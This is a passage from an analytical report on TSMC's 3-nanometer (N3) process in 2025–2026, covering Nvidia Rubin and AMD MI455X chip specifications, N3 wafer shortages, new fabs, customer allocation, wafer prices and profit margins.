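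Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic does not use the wider Tensor Cores, so its speedup provides a check on the estimate. Aubrey's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* lists 80 teraflops (trillions of operations per second) for Blackwell and 130 for Rubin, a factor of 1.6, which is within the estimated range. This check does not completely separate the effect of N3 from that of the wider Tensor Cores, because those cores need transistors that N3 helped to supply. Nvidia also chose how to allocate the transistors. The rate for 64-bit vector arithmetic, which matters to scientific simulation but very little to AI, fell from 40 teraflops to 33.

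Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell, which is close to the increase TSMC gives for pure logic and well above its figure for a mixed chip. One reason may be that Nvidia moved input and output circuits to separate small dies, as valley.town reports, which left more of the large dies for logic. Transistor counts are also an unreliable measure of a process, since they rose 30% from Hopper (80 billion) to Blackwell (104 billion per die) within the same process family and at a similar die size.

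Rubin's power budget is uncertain. Nvidia's datasheet is based on 1,800 watts per GPU in a four-GPU system. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports a claim by the investment bank KeyBanc that Nvidia raised the limit to 2,300 watts to stay ahead of the MI455X. The higher limit would also improve usable yield, because Nvidia could sell dies that need a higher voltage to reach the target speed. At 1,800 watts, Rubin delivers 2.3 times Blackwell's dense 4-bit operations per watt, and at 2,300 watts it delivers 1.8 times. N3P's lower power use contributes a factor of 1.2 to 1.3 in either case.

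Memory bandwidth rose by a factor of 2.75, mainly because Rubin uses HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, whose interface is twice as wide as that of Blackwell's HBM3E. N3 has little to do with this increase. When a language model generates text, bandwidth often limits its speed more than arithmetic does, because the GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly.

Nvidia's largest claims are about how many tokens a rack produces per megawatt (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). According to its datasheet, a Rubin rack produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a Blackwell rack when running the model Kimi K2 Thinking. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Nvidia claimed a gain of 10 to 30 times over Blackwell Ultra for a DeepSeek model with very long inputs, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips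 2026* (2026). N3P can supply only a small part of such gains. In the same talk, Nvidia emphasized sparsity, faster synchronization between GPUs, warm-water cooling and smoothing power peaks. Each figure is a best case for a single model, so neither is a good guide to the average gain.

### Server processors, networking chips and memory

AI creates demand for N3 beyond accelerators. Nvidia pairs each Vera processor with two Rubin GPUs. Vera has 227 billion transistors, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils six next-gen Rubin chips for AI supercomputers*, so it adds about a third to the two GPUs' transistor count. Those transistors may not all be made on N3. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia needed more area than one die can provide and divided Vera into six dies, with all the processor cores on one and the memory and input-output circuits on the others. A company can save N3 wafers by making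 the memory and input-output dies on an older process, as AMD did with the MI350.

Wei expects this demand to grow. In July 2026 he told investors that agentic AI, in which models carry out long tasks with software tools, was leading to "a resurgence in the role of CPUs" in data centers. The tools run largely on CPUs, which an agent can keep busy between calls to the accelerator. Wei added that almost all CPU designers are TSMC customers, whichever instruction set they use.

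There is less evidence about networking chips. Nvidia taped out new switches and network chips at TSMC together with the Rubin GPU and Vera CPU, but the press reports mention a 3-nanometer process only for the GPU and CPU. TSMC reports revenue by process separately from revenue by product type, so its accounts do not show how much N3 capacity networking chips use.

HBM is a newer source of demand for N3. Each stack has a base die at the bottom, which contains the logic that connects the memory chips to the accelerator. Memory makers used to build base dies on their own memory processes, but a logic process allows faster and more efficient circuits. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei included HBM base dies among the uses of N3 that justified building more capacity. He did not say which memory products would use N3 base dies or when, so his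 remark does not show that Rubin's current stacks contain N3 silicon. The potential volume is large because, at eight stacks per GPU, 1,000 racks a month need 576,000 base dies.

### The move to N2

AMD lists the MI455X with a launch date of July 23, 2026, and both 2-nanometer and 3-nanometer processes. The eight compute dies use N2, while other dies in the package use N3, according to WhatPSU's *AMD Unveils Instinct MI400 Series and CDNA 5 Architecture*. AMD therefore still needs N3 wafers, but now for the supporting circuits that it made on N6 a generation earlier.

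AMD's transistor count rose from 185 billion to 320 billion with the Instinct MI455X, a factor of 1.73. Most of the increase must come from a larger total area of silicon and from moving the supporting dies from N6 to N3, because TSMC lists N2P, an improved N2, at only 1.2 times the logic density of N3E, or about 1.15 times that of N3P. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* attributes much of the growth to N2, but TSMC's figures suggest a smaller role. N2P's main advantage for an accelerator is its power use, which TSMC puts at 36% below N3E's at the same speed.

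The newer process gives AMD only a small lead in stated performance. AMD lists 40.3 petaflops for the MI455X in its 4-bit format, 15% more than Rubin's dense rate, though the two companies use different formats and peak rates are hard to sustain. Wccftech's *AMD CEO Shows Off Worlds First 2nm Chips* identifies Venice, the server CPU that accompanies the MI455X, as a 2-nanometer chip as well.

Nvidia appears likely to stay on N3 for longer. Its next planned GPU, Rubin Ultra, shares Rubin's architecture, so it will probably use the same process family. Taiwan's Commercial Times, cited by TrendForce, reported that Nvidia had dropped a plan to put four compute dies in one Rubin Ultra package, because a package seven and a half to eight times the maximum die size would hurt yield and raise costs. In July 2026, there were rumors that Kyber, a new rack design, would slip from 2027 to 2028. Jensen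 Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, did not address the rumors, although the company said its roadmap was intact (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). A delay would leave Nvidia dependent on the current Rubin, and therefore on N3, for more of 2028.

Among custom accelerators, Google's TPU v8 remains on a 3-nanometer process, according to TrendForce. Supply-chain sources cited by Chen (2026) in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* say Amazon is taping out more AI chips and has obtained additional 3-nanometer capacity for Annapurna, its chip-design unit.

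## The shortage of N3 wafers: capacity, allocation and prices, 2025 to 2026

### N3 becomes TSMC's largest source of revenue

N3 first appeared in TSMC's quarterly breakdown of wafer revenue by process family in the third quarter of 2023, with 6%. For the next two years its share followed seasonal demand for phones, rising to 15% at the end of 2023, falling to 9% a quarter later and reaching 26% at the end of 2024. It was 23% in the third quarter of 2025, according to TSMC (2025). heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* described N3 as stagnating at that point, with Apple and MediaTek among its customers, while AI accelerators kept N5 above a third of revenue.

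A year later N3 had overtaken N5. The percentages in the table come from TSMC. The dollar amounts are estimates that assume wafers bring in 85% of TSMC's revenue, since the company expected advanced packaging alone to bring in a low-teens percentage of it in 2026.

| Quarter | N3 share | N5 share | N2 share | High-performance computing, share of total revenue | N3 revenue (estimate) | N5 revenue (estimate) |
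|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 28% | 35% | Not listed | 55% | $8.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Q1 2026 | 25% | 36% | Not listed | 61% | $7.6 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 30% | 33% | 3% | 66% | $10.3 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Q3 2026 | 33% | 28% | 8% | 68% | $13.1 billion | $11.1 billion |

The dip in early 2026 was seasonal, as TSMC's smartphone revenue fell 11% that quarter. Smartphone revenue fell again in the second quarter, but N3 revenue grew, so the growth must have come mainly from data-center chips. N5's revenue stayed at about $11 billion throughout 2026, while N3's rose by about 70% in two quarters.

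### Why TSMC had too little capacity

TSMC normally sets a target capacity for a node, builds up to it and then stops. In April 2026 it announced an exception for N3 because of AI demand. The practice made sense while the biggest customers moved to each new node within a year or two, because a fab (a chip factory) finished late in a node's life could end up half empty.

Timing made the shortage worse. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei said that customers now engage with TSMC at least two to three years ahead. TSMC would therefore have planned much of its 2026 capacity in 2023 and 2024, when N3 mainly served phones and the large accelerators were still on N5. The accelerators then moved to N3 within about 18 months of one another. Cloud companies told Wei in the winter of 2025–26 that they had arranged their electricity supply five or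 six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck.

N3 also competes with N2 for space. TSMC gives its newest node priority on land in Taiwan because production has to stay close to research and development during the ramp-up. This probably helps explain why two of the first three additional N3 fabs are abroad.

TSMC has not disclosed the size of the shortfall. In July 2026 Robert Sanders, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, said that investors assumed demand for 3-nanometer and newer processes was 30% to 50% above supply, and asked whether the true figure was much larger. Wei gave no figure but called the shortfall "a very big gap", according to TSMC. The company doesn't publish N3's capacity either, but supply-chain estimates put it at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in mid-2026.

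### More wafers from existing fabs

The fastest way to ease the shortage is to convert N5 equipment in Tainan to N3. TSMC was doing this in January 2026 and still in October, but it has not disclosed how many tools it has converted or how long a conversion takes. Each conversion reduces N5 capacity, which TSMC still uses to make Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs.

Converting N5 capacity to N3E yields fewer wafers where EUV machines are the limit. By the layer counts given earlier, an N3E wafer needs up to 19 EUV exposures and an N5 wafer needs 14, so the equipment for 100 N5 wafers can process only about 74 N3E wafers. N5's steady revenue suggests that the conversions had not cut N5 output much as of the third quarter of 2026, although higher prices could hide a small decline.

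TSMC also shifts work among its N7, N5 and N3 fabs and tries to get more wafers out of each. Wei said in January that using AI in the company's own fabs might improve productivity by 1% or 2%, which costs TSMC almost nothing. At the reported capacity, that would add 1,600 to 3,500 N3 wafers a month. These gains would arrive sooner than a new fab, but they are far too small to close a gap as large as investors assumed.

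### New fabs in Tainan, Arizona and Japan

TSMC plans two new N3 fabs in Tainan, one due in the first half of 2027 and the other in the first half of 2028. It announced the schedule for the first in April 2026. In the Chinese transcript of the October 2026 earnings call published by 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*, Wei says that the 2027 fab is on schedule and that TSMC has decided to build another in Tainan because of strong demand. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) also counts two fabs. AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026), a summary of the same call, mentions only the 2028 fab, which could be mistaken for the first fab delayed by a year.

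| Fab | Start of volume production (disclosed) | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first additional N3 fab | First half of 2027 | None since April 2026 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 | Originally 2028, then second half of 2027 |
| Tainan, second additional N3 fab | First half of 2028 | Announced October 2026 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 2028 | Process undecided in January 2026, N3 chosen by April |

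TSMC brought the Arizona date forward after American customers urged it to, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). The building is complete and TSMC is installing the equipment.

None of these fabs will help much in 2026. By Wei's rule of thumb, a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. The first Tainan fab would therefore reach full output in 2028 or 2029. The schedule for the second Tainan fab is unusually short, with volume production planned only 15 to 20 months after the announcement. Either TSMC had begun preparing the site before October, or the target is ambitious.

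TSMC has not disclosed the size or cost of the second Tainan fab. It raised its total capital budget for 2026 from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July, but that budget also covers N2 and packaging. Wei attributed part of the increase to higher tool prices. TSMC expects its fabs abroad, which are more expensive to run, to lower its gross margin by about two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four points over the next few years.

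### Who gets the wafers

TSMC says it does not "pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". It has not published any customer's share of N3, so outsiders can't check this. Wei also said in July that TSMC works with customers to allocate wafers to keep the supply of CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators in balance. That gives TSMC some say in how many wafers each customer gets, even if it applies the same rules to all of them.

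The reported figures suggest that phones and PCs still take most of the capacity. TrendForce forecast that AI would use 36% of it in 2026, which works out to 58,000 to 63,000 wafers a month, leaving 64% for everything else. Amazon's share is reportedly growing, but the supply-chain sources don't say whether another customer gave up capacity.

Nvidia's Rubin seems to need a small share of N3 wafers. A thousand racks a month contain 72,000 GPUs, or 144,000 large compute dies. At the yields in the earlier example with 0.1 defects per square centimeter, a wafer gives about 29 flawless dies, or 46 usable ones if Nvidia can tolerate one defective block per die. The GPUs would then need 3,100 to 5,000 wafers a month. Adding a third for the Vera processors brings the total to between 4,000 and 7,000, or 2% to 4% of N3's reported capacity.

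This is far below TrendForce's figure for AI as a whole. Google's and Amazon's accelerators, AMD's MI350 and server CPUs account for some of the difference. Timing may explain more of it, because racks that ship in December contain wafers TSMC started months earlier, and the wafers it starts now are for larger shipments in 2027. The forecast may also be too high. In any case, Rubin's shipments in late 2026 were too small to have caused the shortage by themselves.

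### Packaging, memory and testing

In July 2026 Wei said that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth, and that the gap there was bigger. Testing equipment was also scarce, partly because some products now need more testers.

Because of this, Wei welcomed Intel's rival packaging method, EMIB-T. If Intel packages some of the accelerators, TSMC can sell more wafers, which make up most of its business. AlphaSense reports that TSMC has also signed an agreement with the foundry GlobalFoundries as part of its plans for packaging and testing.

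HBM supply is harder to assess because TSMC doesn't make the memory chips and mentions them only in passing on its earnings calls. The best sign of scarcity in those calls is Wei's remark that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. A margin that high suggests that buyers are competing for supply and pushing up prices.

If packaging or HBM is the tighter limit, extra N3 wafers for accelerators would only produce dies that are left in storage. Extra wafers would still help makers of phone chips and other products that need neither CoWoS nor HBM. The new fabs could therefore end the N3 shortage without ending the accelerator shortage.

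### Samsung and Intel

Samsung and Intel offer advanced processes, but their design rules differ from TSMC's, so a customer would have to redo much of a design to move it. In January Wei estimated that it takes two to three years to learn a process well enough to design a product for it, and another one to two years to ramp up production. By that estimate, a company that started in mid-2026 would reach high volume between mid-2029 and mid-2031, after all four additional N3 fabs are due to open. Wei has an interest in making a switch sound slow, but his estimate fits the history of Rubin and N3 fairly well.

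Some business has gone to Samsung, which makes the LPU, an inference chip that Nvidia gained through an acquisition, and has signed deals with Tesla, according to analysts on TSMC's April call. TSMC responded that it was working with the LPU customer on the next generation. Samsung's reported 3-nanometer yield of 50% in mid-2025 would be a serious problem for a large accelerator die. SemiWiki writes that N3 has no competition among foundries that serve outside customers. That seems right for finished 3-nanometer designs in 2026, but less so for new designs, whose makers can still choose Samsung's or Intel's next process.

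Elon Musk's planned Terafab could add capacity in the United States. In October, Wei said TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of that capacity, on the condition that TSMC run the fab. The talks had not produced an agreement.

### What a wafer costs

TSMC doesn't disclose wafer prices. Press reports from late 2022 put an N3 wafer at about $20,000 and an N5 wafer at about $16,000. That 25% premium is between the earlier estimates of 16% and 35%.

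The revenue estimates above allow a rough check of wafer prices in 2026. At the reported capacity, TSMC makes 480,000 to 525,000 N3 wafers a quarter. Dividing N3's estimated revenue by that number gives an average price of $19,500 to $21,400 in the second quarter and $25,000 to $27,300 in the third. The second range is probably too high because TSMC shipped more wafers in the third quarter. Both ranges also combine different versions of N3 and different customers' terms. Still, they suggest that $20,000 remained a reasonable figure in mid-2026 and that the average price has risen since.

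Press reports described a price rise of up to 15% for N3 in the second half of 2026. N3 revenue grew by about 28% from the second quarter to the third, so TSMC must have sold at least 11% more wafers, even if every customer paid the full increase at once. In October Wei said that prices depend on the production site and the technology, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026). An N3 wafer from Arizona may therefore cost more than one from Tainan.

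The next table applies a 15% price increase to a $20,000 wafer, using the die sizes and the lower defect density from the earlier cost model.

| Die | Cost at $20,000 per wafer | Cost at $23,000 per wafer | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator, 800 mm², flawless dies only | $695 | $799 | $104 |
| Accelerator, 800 mm², one spare block | $435 | $500 | $65 |
| Phone chip, 100 mm² | $35 | $40 | $5 |

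A GPU with two such dies would cost $130 to $210 more to make, or up to about $280 more if the wafer cost $27,000 before the price increase. That is very little for a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. A $5 increase on a phone chip matters more, because phones sell for far less and their makers were already paying more for memory.

A 15% rise is therefore unlikely to reduce AI companies' orders, and TSMC has to ration wafers in other ways. Wei said in July that he would like to charge four or five times as much, but that customers could not survive it. That is plausible for phone makers, whose $35 chip would cost $140 or more. Makers of large accelerators could probably afford it, though the two dies in a GPU would rise from about $870 to $3,500–4,350. TSMC seems to be giving up short-term revenue to keep its customers' trust, and has described its pricing in similar terms.

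### N3's profit margin

N3 at first lowered TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs. New equipment loses book value quickly, and when output and yields are low, that cost is spread over fewer working chips. In January 2026 TSMC forecast that N3's margin would reach the company average that year, and in April it narrowed the forecast to the second half.

TSMC's average gross margin rose from 62.3% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, so to match it N3 had to become considerably more profitable than a forecast made a year earlier would have required. In his prepared remarks in October, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, attributed the pressure on margins to N2 and the overseas fabs and did not mention N3. This fits the forecast, but it doesn't confirm that N3 had reached the average, which was then 66.4%.

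N3's margin may rise further. Bank of America analyst Haas Liu pointed out that TSMC will have fully depreciated some of the original N3 equipment by 2027. Huang gave no forecast but said that margins on earlier nodes were generally very high once their equipment was fully depreciated. The new fabs will limit any increase because their depreciation is only beginning.

### If demand weakens before the fabs open

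TSMC is adding N3 capacity for 2027 to 2029 based on orders and forecasts from 2026. When asked in January whether AI demand was real, Wei said he was "very nervous about it" and that careless investment would be "a big disaster". By July he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but was not sure whether it would dip before then.

In a shortage, customers have a reason to ask for more than they need, and several may be counting on winning the same business. Wei said he believed each customer's forecast, but that all of them added together were "not a truth", so TSMC discounts the total. It also checks data centers' progress so that its chips do not end up in storage, and by October it was sending its own teams to inspect sites and power supplies in the United States. These checks can detect a data center that is behind schedule, but they are less useful for judging whether its owner will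 still want to expand two years later.

N3 could also lose customers while AI demand stays strong. AMD has already moved the compute dies of its newest accelerator to N2, and TSMC expects the annual capacity of the N2 family to more than double in 2027. If Nvidia and the cloud companies follow quickly, the Japanese fab and the second Tainan fab could open just as customers move their most valuable orders from N3 to N2. TSMC would then need orders for CPUs, HBM base dies, supporting dies and cheaper phone chips to fill those fabs. It could probably cut prices on its older N3 lines and still make money, but it would have years of depreciation left to cover on the new fabs.
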